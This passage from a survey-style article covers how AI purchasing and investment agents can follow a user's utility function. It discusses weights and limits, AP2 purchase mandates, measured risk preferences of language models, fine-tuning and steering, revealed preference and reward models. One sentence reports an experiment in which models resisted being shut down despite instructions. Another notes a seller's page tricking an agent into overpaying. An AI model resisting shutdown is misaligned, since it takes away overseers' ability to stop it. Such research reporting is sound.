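| Park | $185 | 15 min | 8.8 | 137 |
| Harbour | $205 | 8 min | 9.3 | 151 |
| Plaza | $390 | 5 min | 8.6 | −56 |

An agent that uses the weights will book the Harbour. If the user also sets a limit of $200, the agent has to book the Park, and the user loses the equivalent of $14 a night because the Harbour was $5 over the limit. Limits also leave the choice open when several options satisfy them. If the user asks only for a price of at most $200, a rating of at least 8 and a walk of at most 30 minutes, both the Station and the Park qualify, and the agent needs another rule to pick one.

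Limits are useful because they still work when the weights are wrong. A programmer could easily enter the hourly rate of $120 where the program expects the per-minute rate of $2. The agent would then book the Plaza at $390, but with the $200 limit it would still book the Park.

Under a lexicographic priority, each attribute only breaks ties in the ones ranked above it, as in the first section's rule of always taking the lower fare. Exact ties in price or distance are rare, so lower-ranked attributes hardly ever count. If price comes first, the agent books the Lodge, 45 minutes away. If the walk comes first, it books the Plaza and pays $185 more than at the Harbour to save three minutes. Someone who says "location first" probably doesn't mean such a strict priority.

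Priorities make more sense when the first attribute has only a few levels. A wheelchair user could put step-free access first and use weights to choose among the hotels that have it. If at least one hotel qualifies, this gives the same result as a hard limit. If none does, the priority makes the agent book the best of the inaccessible hotels, while the limit stops it from booking anything, which is clearly better for this user.

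Benavoli and colleagues recommend lexicographic utilities for instructions that no gain elsewhere should outweigh. The utility is then a list of numbers that the agent compares in order, rather than a single number. One of their examples gives the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, strict priority over anything a user types. Under uncertainty, though, strict priority lets a tiny difference in probability override everything ranked below it. If step-free access comes first, an agent that is 99.1% sure that one hotel is step-free and 99.2% sure of another would have to book the second at any price, unless someone told it to ignore such small differences.

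### Purchase mandates

Payment protocols for agents express limits in a form that a merchant's software can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and has since released version 0.2 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The user may be asleep then, so they have to authorise the purchase in advance.

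Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, this takes four steps:

1. The agent tells the user what it understands the task to be and drafts two "open" mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. These list the conditions that the purchase must meet.
2. The user signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model.
3. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs "closed" mandates for that specific purchase.
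4. The merchant checks the purchase against the conditions in the checkout mandate, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandate. Either can refuse.

These checks also have to run in ordinary code. If a seller's web page tricks the agent into trying to pay $1,500, the payment should fail regardless of what the agent believes about the tickets. A user who is present can skip the open mandates and approve the finished cart.

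A mandate of this kind sets limits but doesn't rank the options within them, so it isn't a utility function. Seats at $990 and better seats at $600 may both satisfy it, and the agent could buy either. AP2 explicitly leaves open how the agent works out what the user wants. Even the limits can be hard to write. Developers can define new kinds of condition, but each one needs an algorithm to evaluate it, so "near the main stage" would have to become something like a list of seating blocks. Mandates cap what a user can lose, much as a prepaid card does, but the agent still decides what to buy within those limits.

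### Reading preferences from a model's probabilities

That agent is usually a language model, and language models don't always follow even simple instructions. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told models to allow a shutdown partway through a series of tasks. Most of the models were more likely to resist the shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though models are supposed to give the system prompt precedence over other instructions.

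If the instructions leave a trade-off open, the model settles it in some way of its own. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how models do this when they choose investments. Their method depends on how a language model picks its next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model computes a score uᵢ, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary, and picks each token with probability

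P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. This formula is identical to that of a standard random utility model, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility plus noise:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

The match is exact if the noise terms εᵢ are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Daniel McFadden developed this model in the 1970s to study human choices. If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B and the temperature is 1, the odds are e² to 1, and the language model picks A over B about 88% of the time. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but they can read a language model's scores directly if its weights are public.

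The match doesn't show that a model has preferences in any interesting sense, because a model with random weights would fit the formula just as well. Within one prompt, the scores always rank the answers consistently because they are numbers. To show preferences, a model must also score the same options consistently across prompts, and Buchanan and Foster designed six tests of this.

Each prompt offered two portfolios, described only by expected return and standard deviation (the typical size of swings in return), and asked for a one-letter answer. The portfolios came from a grid of 170, with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Seven of the twelve models had public weights. The other five came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their probabilities came mostly from repeated answers. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

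| Test | Requirement | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.76 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get the same probability | 0 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk gets the higher probability | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices between pairs do not form a cycle | 0.86 to 1 |
| Continuity | As a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one, the model passes through indifference | 1 wherever tested |
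| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models did well on the tests about the portfolios' content and poorly on the two about presentation. Most favoured whichever portfolio came first, and some always chose the same position when the two portfolios were identical.

Results in Buchanan and Foster's appendix show that the order also affects choices between portfolios that differ. Their argument that the effect has no economic consequence covers only identical portfolios, where it makes no difference which one the model picks. They showed the seven open models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both risk and return. It happened in 14% of pairs with a real trade-off between the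 two, and in 42% of pairs that were about equally good by the utility function they had fitted. Portfolios that the model rates about equally may not be equally good for the user, so the order in which a website lists its funds could leave the user with a worse one. Asking four of the smaller models to reason before they answered made the position effect larger in all four.

The sixth test matters for shopping because sellers can easily add a bad option to a page. A score of 0.5 on a comparison means the extra portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. The lowest average, 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4, means a factor of about 15. The model's top choice often stays the same after such a change, so the risk is again greatest when the options are nearly tied.

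### The models' default attitude to risk

To measure risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility function with one unknown, β:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ is its standard deviation, both in percent. An investor with a β of zero considers only the expected return, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β values between 0.0031 and 0.0114.

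This range is wide enough that a user who asks for "a good fund" could end up with a different one depending on which model answers. Suppose a calm portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and a volatile one returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The volatile one has the higher utility if β is below 0.0053. GPT-4o, at about 0.007, would lean towards the calm portfolio, while the smaller GPT-4o mini, at about 0.004, would lean towards the volatile one.

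The estimates also depend on the prompt. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open models with two other wordings, one of which gave the same figures in a more compact layout. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with a neutral rephrasing and 0.00015 with the compact layout, which is close to indifference to risk. β thus varied by a factor of 60 for this one model, but by less than a factor of four across the twelve models under a single wording. It varied much less for other models, and for Gemma 4 it stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

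### Training a model towards a chosen utility function

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, can change a default that doesn't suit the user. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001, which is almost neutral to risk, and another towards 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they used the chosen function to calculate how much better A was than B. They then trained the model until the gap between its scores for the two letters was proportional to that difference. Further terms penalised the model for favouring a position, for answering with anything other than the letters on offer, and for changing the odds when a worse third option appeared. Training the more risk-averse version on several thousand generated menus took less than an hour.

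On menus that the model had not seen in training, the estimated β was 0.00456 for the target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for the target of 0.0001. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but the paper's standard errors imply intervals that narrowly exclude them. The gaps between estimates and targets are too small to matter for most choices. The position effect almost disappeared, with reflexivity scores of about 0.99.

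A model can have the right β and still choose inconsistently. An earlier version of the training, without the extra penalties, also hit both targets but scored only 0.59 and 0.36 on independence of irrelevant alternatives. With the penalties, the scores rose to 0.80 for the risk-averse model and 0.95 for the nearly neutral one. The original Llama scored higher than the risk-averse model, at 0.92, but the comparison is a bit unfair because the original barely reacted to the portfolios. It responded to differences in utility about 19 times more weakly, so its odds of choosing one portfolio over another could not change much.

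Portfolios are an easy case, since the prompt contains everything the function needs. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, studied a harder case, games in which the best move depends on what another player will do. They first had GPT-4o play three standard games in 50 sessions, with six sets of payoffs for each game. One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first player, compared with 30% for the people in an earlier study, and its choices hardly changed with the payoffs.

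Lu and colleagues then wrote two utility functions. The self-interested agent's utility is its own expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other player. The moral agent's utility is

u = ½ (own expected payoff) + ½ (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

The second half represents Kant's idea that one should act as one would want everyone to act. They computed the best strategy under each function for 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on each set. The training examples included the reasoning as well as the answer. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 81 and mutual defection gives each 38. If only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. The self-interested agent assumes that the other player will cooperate 28% of the time if it cooperates and 11% of the time if it defects. When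 it moves first, it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it cooperates. When it moves second, it defects whatever the other player did.

The two copies behaved differently afterwards. When playing second in the prisoner's dilemma with a partner who had cooperated, the self-interested agent never cooperated and the moral agent cooperated 89% of the time. But the self-interested agent cooperated every time it moved first, even when its stated beliefs implied a higher expected payoff from defecting. In the first set of payoffs, those beliefs implied an expected payoff of 27.5 from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many cases in which cooperating first was correct. If so, the model had learned from the examples to cooperate when moving first and was not calculating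 which move had the higher expected payoff.

The other two games were not in the training data, and there the self-interested agent often acted against its own interest:

- In the trust game, one player invests money with another, who can share the proceeds or keep them. Keeping them always pays more, but the agent shared 55% of the time.
- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. When the offer was 15 points and rejecting it left the agent with 10, the agent rejected every time.

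When Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to all the choices, the moral agent's weight on the Kantian part was 0.41, reasonably close to the target of 0.5. The self-interested agent's weight was 0.17, further from its target of zero than the untrained model's 0.05.

Lu and colleagues also asked the agents about self-driving cars that must choose between the passengers and a larger number of pedestrians. The self-interested agent rated its willingness to buy a car that minimises deaths at 88 out of 100 with a coworker on board and 20 with a family member. They take this as a sign of self-interest. But the same agent rated its willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers at 0 when a family member was on board, which is hard to explain by self-interest. The training changed how the model behaves outside the games, but not always in the way that the utility function used to produce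 the examples would predict.

Newer models may need less of this training. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two small models that reason before they answer, played almost exactly as self-interested players should without fine-tuning. This helps a user who wants a self-interested agent, but a user with other preferences still has to change the model's behaviour.

### Prompts and internal features

The easiest way to make a language model follow a utility function is to describe the preference in the prompt. When Lu and colleagues told the original GPT-4o that it was purely self-interested, or that it balanced self-interest with morality, it still cooperated at high rates in both cases. But these prompts didn't include the utility function itself, so we can't tell whether the model would have followed an explicit formula.

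Describing the user works no better when the task gets complicated. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small open models 400 invented personas. Llama 3 8B classified 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving. When investing $10 for each persona, it put an average of $6.33 into shares for the men and $5.11 for the women. The difference vanished in a harder task, where the model had to compare a gamble with a series of guaranteed amounts. Its estimated attitude to gains was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women. The results on the simple tasks aren't very reassuring either, because a cautious man would not want an agent to take risks for him because he is a man.

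A prompt can also change more than the user intended. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, compared prompting with a direct adjustment inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal state into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. For Google's Gemma 2 9B this gave 131,072 features, including one for avoidance and caution. The adjustment adds a multiple of that feature to the internal state:

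r′ = r + αd

Here r is the state, d is the direction that represents the feature, and α sets the strength. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same.

The model had to choose between US government bonds and a fund that tracks US shares. As Chen and colleagues increased α, the probability of choosing bonds rose smoothly. When they instead told the model to be "10%", "20%" or "30%" more risk-averse, the probability moved in jumps. The jumps remained when they used smaller steps and when they switched to the much stronger GPT-5.5. Nobody has defined what "20% more risk-averse" means, though, so it is hard to call the jumps mistakes.

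In a second experiment, two projects carried exactly the same risk, but one was worth $12 million and the other $7 million, so the model should have chosen the first however risk-averse it was. With the internal adjustment, it did so at every strength tested. When prompts asked for more and more risk aversion, it eventually switched to the $7 million project. The prompt had also strengthened features related to hedging and weakened those related to capital budgeting, and Chen and colleagues think this explains the error.

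A delegated agent can't easily use this method yet because it requires access to the model's internal state, which companies don't usually give to users. The strength α is also not a parameter of any utility function, so to give a user a β of 0.0045, someone would have to try different values of α and estimate β from the model's choices each time. Fine-tuning targets the utility function directly but requires a separate training run for each new function.

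### Whether a model's preferences are stable enough to use

All these methods assume that a measured preference belongs to the model and isn't produced by the test. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned this assumption for surveys that measure which culture's values a model represents. They tested three assumptions behind these surveys: that the result doesn't depend on the survey's design, that a model's answers on some issues predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can reliably make the model represent a given culture. They concluded that the surveys have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks. They studied cultural values, not purchases, but all three assumptions also matter for a delegated agent.

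The original Llama 3.1 8B's results support their objection to the test's design, since its measured risk aversion depended heavily on the wording. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect of option order. But Buchanan and Foster report the three-wording comparison only for the original models, so we don't know whether the trained ones would keep their β if the same portfolios appeared in a table. The experiment would be easy to run, and the answer matters because real fund pages come in many layouts.

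The evidence that training carries over from one kind of choice to another is weaker still. Buchanan and Foster's new menus had the same format as the training menus, with two figures for each portfolio and a one-letter answer. A real investment also involves fees, taxes and the date when the user needs the money, and their utility function includes none of these. Lu and colleagues tested their agents on unfamiliar games, but the self-interested agent shared money and turned down points that it should have taken according to its utility function.

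The fine-tuning results are the best answer to the third doubt, because they show that training can set a model's behaviour quite precisely where prompts could not. The results so far cover only one parameter, two target values and one small model that answers without reasoning.

When the function is as simple as the hotel formula, the agent can avoid much of the problem by passing each hotel's price, walking time and rating to an ordinary program, which computes the scores and returns the best option. The arithmetic then doesn't depend on the order of the listings or the wording of the prompt. The language model still has to find the hotels, read their attributes correctly, and notice when the formula leaves out something that matters, such as building work next door.

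## Learning a utility function from past choices

Many users don't know the weights they would need to write down a utility function. But most have a purchase history, and an agent can look for a function under which each purchase was the best option available. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what a user's choices imply about their wants, given the alternatives. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, and later work established the exact conditions under which a set of purchases fits some utility function.

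### Testing purchases for consistency

Suppose a user buys rice and beans on two days:

| Day | Rice, per lb | Beans, per lb | Order | Cost | Cost of the other day's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 4 lb rice, 1 lb beans | $9 | $6 |
| Friday | $1 | $2 | 1 lb rice, 4 lb beans | $9 | $6 |

On both Monday and Friday, the user could have bought the other day's order and had $3 left for more of both foods. If more food is always better, each order must have a higher utility than the other, which is impossible. So no utility function that rises with the quantity of each food fits both purchases. Without the requirement that utility rises, a constant function would fit any purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in their survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

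With the orders swapped, the user buys 1 pound of rice and 4 of beans on Monday, and 4 of rice and 1 of beans on Friday, getting more of the cheaper food each time. Each order costs $6, and the other one would have cost $9. If the user had only $6 to spend, neither purchase shows which order they like better, so the two purchases don't conflict.

Samuelson's weak axiom forbids direct conflicts between two purchases. With two goods, this is all we need to check. With three goods, purchases can also conflict in a circle:

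- On Monday, rice costs $2, beans $1 and lentils $3, and the user buys a pound of rice.
- On Tuesday, beans cost $2, lentils $1 and rice $3, and the user buys a pound of beans.
- On Wednesday, lentils cost $2, rice $1 and beans $3, and the user buys a pound of lentils.

Together, these purchases put rice above beans, beans above lentils and lentils above rice, even though no two of them conflict. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to rule out such cycles.

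The version in common use today is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which Hal Varian named in 1982. On occasion t, the user faces prices pₜ and orders the bundle xₜ, when any other bundle x would have cost pₜ·x. The order xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning the user could have bought xₛ for the same money or less. It is strictly revealed preferred if xₛ would have cost less. GARP forbids any chain in which x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃ and so on up to some xₖ, while xₖ is strictly revealed preferred to x₁.

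A user can violate GARP without making a mistake if the shop sells only whole bags. Suppose a user with $3 likes a bag of rice and a bag of beans equally. They might buy the rice when it costs $3 and the beans cost $2, and the beans when the prices are reversed. Each time they spent a dollar more than they needed to, but they lost nothing if they had no other use for it. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Polisson and Quah that limits this exception: if the user can spend leftover money on something divisible, a utility maximiser's purchases must satisfy GARP. Most shoppers can, so the test is still useful.

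### Afriat's theorem

Consistent behaviour obviously has to satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is also sufficient: if a finite set of purchases satisfies it, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits them all. (Concave means, roughly, that returns do not increase.) His theorem also shows how to build the function. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

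uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of order t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar on that occasion. A computer can find such numbers quickly by linear programming. The utility function is then

U(x) = the smallest, over all t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)

To see why this works, take any order xₜ. Term t of the formula equals uₜ at xₜ, and by the inequalities no other term is smaller, so U(xₜ) = uₜ. Any other bundle y that the user could have afforded on that occasion cost no more than xₜ, so term t is at most uₜ at y. U(y) is the smallest of the terms, so it cannot exceed uₜ either, and no affordable bundle had higher utility than the one the user ordered.

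For the swapped purchases, each order would have cost $3 more than the one the user bought. With both λs set to 1, the inequalities only require that u₁ and u₂ differ by at most 3. Setting both to 6 gives

U(x, y) = min(2x + y, x + 2y)

for x pounds of rice and y of beans. This function scores the two orders equally. But u₁ = 6 and u₂ = 8 also satisfy the inequalities, and they give min(2x + y, x + 2y + 2), which scores the order with more rice higher. Both functions fit the purchases perfectly.

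This is a problem of identifiability, or whether the data determine a single function. Afriat's construction generally produces a family of functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the same family in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. The purchases also can't show whether a user's returns diminish, because by Afriat's theorem, if any preferences without a satiation point fit the data, a concave function does too.

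### Why a perfect fit may not predict anything

A delegated agent has to choose at prices the user has not faced. Suppose rice and beans now cost $1 a pound each and the budget is $5. An agent that maximises min(2x + y, x + 2y) orders 2.5 pounds of each. An agent that maximises min(2x + y, x + 2y + 2) orders 3.5 pounds of rice and 1.5 pounds of beans. GARP alone rules out only orders with less than 1 pound or more than 4 pounds of rice.

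More purchases would narrow this range, but no number is always enough. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2006 that if the only assumption is that utility rises with each good, no algorithm can guarantee useful predictions from a finite number of purchases for every possible pattern of prices (recounted in Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012, *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*). This is because some arbitrarily long lists of budgets let a user buy either more or less of a good on each budget, in any combination, and some utility function would still fit. On such a list, knowing the purchases on the first thousand budgets doesn't help predict the next one. Zadimoghaddam and Roth add that a function built by Afriat's method takes as much space to write down as the purchases, so it tends to overfit.

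Learning becomes possible if we restrict the kind of utility function. Zadimoghaddam and Roth studied users with linear utilities, for whom every unit of a good adds the same amount of utility, and who can buy only a limited quantity of each good. Such a user buys goods in order of value per dollar until the money runs out. Suppose they buy coffee at $6 a pack and leave tea at $4. Coffee must be worth at least 1.5 times as much to them as tea. If they later leave coffee at $10 and buy tea at $4, coffee is worth at most 2.5 times as much. The agent can now predict which of the two the user will buy first unless the price ratio falls between 1.5 and 2.5. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm keeps these two bounds for every pair of goods and tightens them with each purchase.

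For n goods and an error rate of δ, the algorithm needs on the order of n² ln(n²/δ)/δ purchases. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to about n/δ and showed that no method can do substantially better. With ten goods and a 5% error rate, the number of purchases falls from about 15,000 to 200, ignoring constants. A household might place 200 grocery orders in a few years, but few people book that many flights.

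Some families of functions take far less data to learn. If the user wants goods only in fixed proportions, such as two wheels per bicycle frame, Balcan and colleagues found that the number of purchases needed doesn't grow with the number of goods. The swapped purchases of rice and beans also become informative if we assume a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), meaning that each 1% change in relative prices changes the ratio of the amounts bought by a fixed percentage. Only one CES ranking fits both purchases, and √x + √y represents it. It predicts that the user will buy exactly 2.5 pounds of each at the new prices, whereas GARP allowed anything from 1 to 4 pounds of rice.

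The assumption may be wrong. The Cobb–Douglas function from the pantry example implies that a user spends a fixed share of the budget on rice. This user spent a third on Monday and two thirds on Friday, so no Cobb–Douglas function fits, although the purchases are consistent. Balcan and colleagues extended their method to users who follow a linear utility function only most of the time. Their guarantees also assume that future prices and budgets come from the same distribution as past ones. An agent that learned from everyday prices has no such guarantee during a clearance sale.

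Sellers can learn from the same purchases. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization* gives an algorithm for a merchant who sees only what a consumer buys. The algorithm infers at least part of the consumer's utility function, then sets prices to maximise profit.

### Noisy choices and the logit formula

GARP treats one inconsistent purchase as a refutation. In a random utility model, an odd choice is just unlikely. The most common version is the logit model, whose formula the previous section used for a language model's tokens. For a user choosing among options with attributes, it becomes

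P(j) = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ), with uⱼ = w₁x₁ⱼ + w₂x₂ⱼ + … + wₙxₙⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the level of attribute i in option j, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The flight formula in the first section put the one-stop flight $50 ahead of the nonstop and $430 ahead of the overnight flight. If $50 counts as one unit of utility, the traveller picks the one-stop flight 73% of the time, the nonstop 27% of the time, and the overnight flight almost never.

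A program learns the weights by finding the ones that make the user's actual choices most probable. Suppose a traveller has chosen between the same two flights ten times and taken the one-stop seven times. The best estimate of the difference in utility is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The program can't work out how much of that difference comes from the fare and how much from the travel time unless it also has data on choices in which fares and times differed by other amounts.

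From choices alone, the agent also can't separate the scale of the weights from the amount of noise. It can't distinguish a user with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with weak preferences who chooses carefully. The ratio of two weights doesn't depend on their scale, so the agent can still learn, for example, that the user values an hour at $20.

The logit formula is known to handle similar options poorly. If the airline lists the one-stop flight twice, the formula predicts that the nonstop's share will fall from 27% to 16%. A real traveller would probably choose the nonstop as often as before.

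Developers of language models use the two-option case to train reward models. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the Bradley–Terry model that they rely on is a logit with two alternatives:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The reward model is a neural network that computes r. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of −log P over the comparisons people made. The formula depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so comparisons between answers to the same request give no information about how answers to different requests compare. An AI travel agent trained this way on pairs of Paris hotels and pairs of Rome hotels could rank the hotels in each city, but it couldn't learn from those comparisons which city the user would rather visit.

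Rawat simulated how much the choice of function matters. In the simulation, a worker who values a job's wage and amenities compares pairs of 15-period career paths. A program estimates the worker's utility from these comparisons and then works out which jobs to accept.

| Utility function fitted to the comparisons | Result, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Correct form, one unknown weight | 99.9% after 25 comparisons |
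| Neural network, about 1,200 parameters | 99.9% after 5,000 comparisons |
| One unknown weight, all amenities treated as average | stays at 91% however many comparisons it gets |

The model with the correct form needed 1/200 as much data as the neural network. But more comparisons could not correct the model that ignored differences in amenities, because its utility function left them out. A developer who is unsure of the form therefore has a reason to use the neural network, even though it needs more data.

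Reward models usually pool comparisons from many people, which can cause an error that a single user's data cannot. Rawat recounts a proof by Ge and colleagues that a pooled Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward function can rank one option above another even though everyone prefers the other. In Rawat's simulation with 2,000 comparisons per pair, this happened in all 30 runs. The two options were nearly identical, so nobody would have lost much. Still, a pooled model used as an agent's starting point may not respect even unanimous preferences.

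### Can a language model learn preferences from a list of choices?

A developer could skip the formulas and paste the user's past choices into a language model's prompt. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, using simulated users whose utility functions they knew exactly. In each round, a user splits a budget of 100 between two assets. One of the two pays out, each with a 50% chance, and the prices vary at random. The user's utility is

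U = q·u(better outcome) + (1 − q)·u(worse outcome), with q = 1/(2 + δ) and u(z) = (z¹⁻ᵖ − 1)/(1 − ρ), where the exponent is 1 − ρ

The parameter ρ measures ordinary risk aversion, or how quickly extra money loses its value. δ measures disappointment aversion, the extra weight the user puts on the worse outcome. When δ is zero, both outcomes count equally, and when it is negative, the user is "elation seeking" and gives extra weight to the better one. A user with a δ of 0.1 buys equal amounts of both assets whenever the prices are within 10% of each other. With a δ of 0.9, they do so until one asset costs almost twice as much as the other.

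Kim and colleagues varied δ from −0.9 to 0.9 and ρ from 0.2 to 0.95. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 a history of 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 optimal choices and asked for recommendations on 25 new budgets, repeating each request 30 times. The prompts did not mention the utility function. With no history, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximised the expected return.

For a user close to the median person in an earlier experiment (δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.45), five choices were enough to bring GPT-5's recommendations within 5% of the best allocation on average. Another 120 choices did not improve them further. To compare users, Kim and colleagues divided the utility loss after 125 choices by the loss after five, so a ratio below 1 means the extra choices helped. They also estimated which δ and ρ would best explain each model's recommendations.

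| System | Utility loss after 125 choices, relative to five | Risk aversion | Disappointment aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Similar or higher for most users; much lower mainly for risk-averse elation seekers | Learned when it was high | Mostly not learned, except at the extreme of 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Higher for most users; lower for the most disappointment-averse | Learned worst when δ was near zero | Learned mainly when it was strong |
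| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lower for most users | Learned | Learned |
| Support vector regression | Often below 5% of the earlier loss | Learned | Learned, except for some extreme elation seekers |

Kim and colleagues tested three conventional methods, including support vector regression, on the same histories, and all three improved consistently with more data. The histories therefore contained information that GPT-5 and Gemini failed to use.

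The ratios don't show how much a user would lose. A method that starts badly can improve a lot and still be worse than one that was nearly right after five choices. If one asset costs twice as much as the other and ρ is 0.45, ignoring disappointment aversion (treating δ as zero) wastes only about 0.2% of the budget for a user with a δ of 0.1, but more than 10% for a user with a δ of 0.9. GPT-5's failure to learn this trait is therefore nearly harmless for typical users but causes large losses for unusually cautious ones.

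Some of GPT-5's other errors were worse. For a user with low risk aversion (δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.2), it settled on equal amounts of both assets after 125 choices, which wastes about 18% of the budget at a price ratio of two. After seeing a single choice, in which the user bought almost only asset A because it was cheap, GPT-5 recommended asset A even at prices where it was much more expensive. It had copied the purchase without accounting for the price. A shopping agent could make the same mistake with a brand that the user buys only on sale.

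Stronger models have since replaced all three, and the differences between them suggest that the failures are not inherent to language models. The simulated users also never made mistakes, which made the task easier than learning from real people.

Language models may be more useful for supplying a first guess. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) proposed this in *Agentic-Priors* for agents that have not yet seen any of their user's choices. A language model reads a description of the task and the user, for example a middle-aged Swiss commuter, and estimates how much this person would pay to save an hour. Their program converts the answer into logit weights and treats them as a prior, a starting belief about the user. It then updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each choice:

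new belief about w ∝ (probability of the choice given w) × (old belief about w)

They tested the method on seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, nearly all from surveys. Before the first choice, its predictions were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those of a prior with no information. When the language model alone predicted directly from a list of past choices, it was never significantly more accurate than the combined method and was sometimes 18 points less accurate.

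The first guess quickly loses its value once other users' data are available. It was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 users, measured by the probability it gave to people's actual choices. Most of that value came from the task description, and adding facts about the user helped little on most datasets. The language model was also badly overconfident. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity and had to widen the ranges about 16-fold.

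### Training a forecaster on consistent choices

People often fail the GARP test. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, used data from an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times at varying prices. Only 20 satisfied GARP over all 50 choices.

Most of the others were close to consistent. A standard measure of consistency, the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest fraction by which we can multiply every budget in the comparisons and leave no conflicts. The first pair of rice and bean orders scores 0.67, because the user spent $9 when the other order cost $6. The average score in the experiment was 0.87. Aguiar and Kashaev warn that such scores depend heavily on the experiment's design.

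They asked whether a forecasting model would predict these people better if it was first trained on consistent behaviour. They used Chronos-2, an Amazon model trained on many kinds of time series. For the training data, they generated 50,000 artificial consumers with 50 purchases each. For each purchase, a program drew affordable bundles at random until it found one that kept the consumer's history consistent with GARP. By Afriat's theorem, each of these histories fits some utility function, so the researchers did not have to choose a functional form. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 of the consumers and kept the rest for validation.

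The model then predicted each real person's later choices from their first 35. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles.

| Choices predicted | Random affordable bundle | Original Chronos-2 | After training on consistent histories | Reduction in error from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 31.5 | 20.5 | 14.1 | 31% |
| Next 5 | 30.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 17% |
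| Next 10 | 29.8 | 16.8 | 13.9 | 17% |
| Next 15 | 30.0 | 17.3 | 14.2 | 18% |

Over ten choices, the forecasts improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. The trained model predicted the choices of people who satisfied GARP only slightly better than those of the rest, with average scores of 0.72 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

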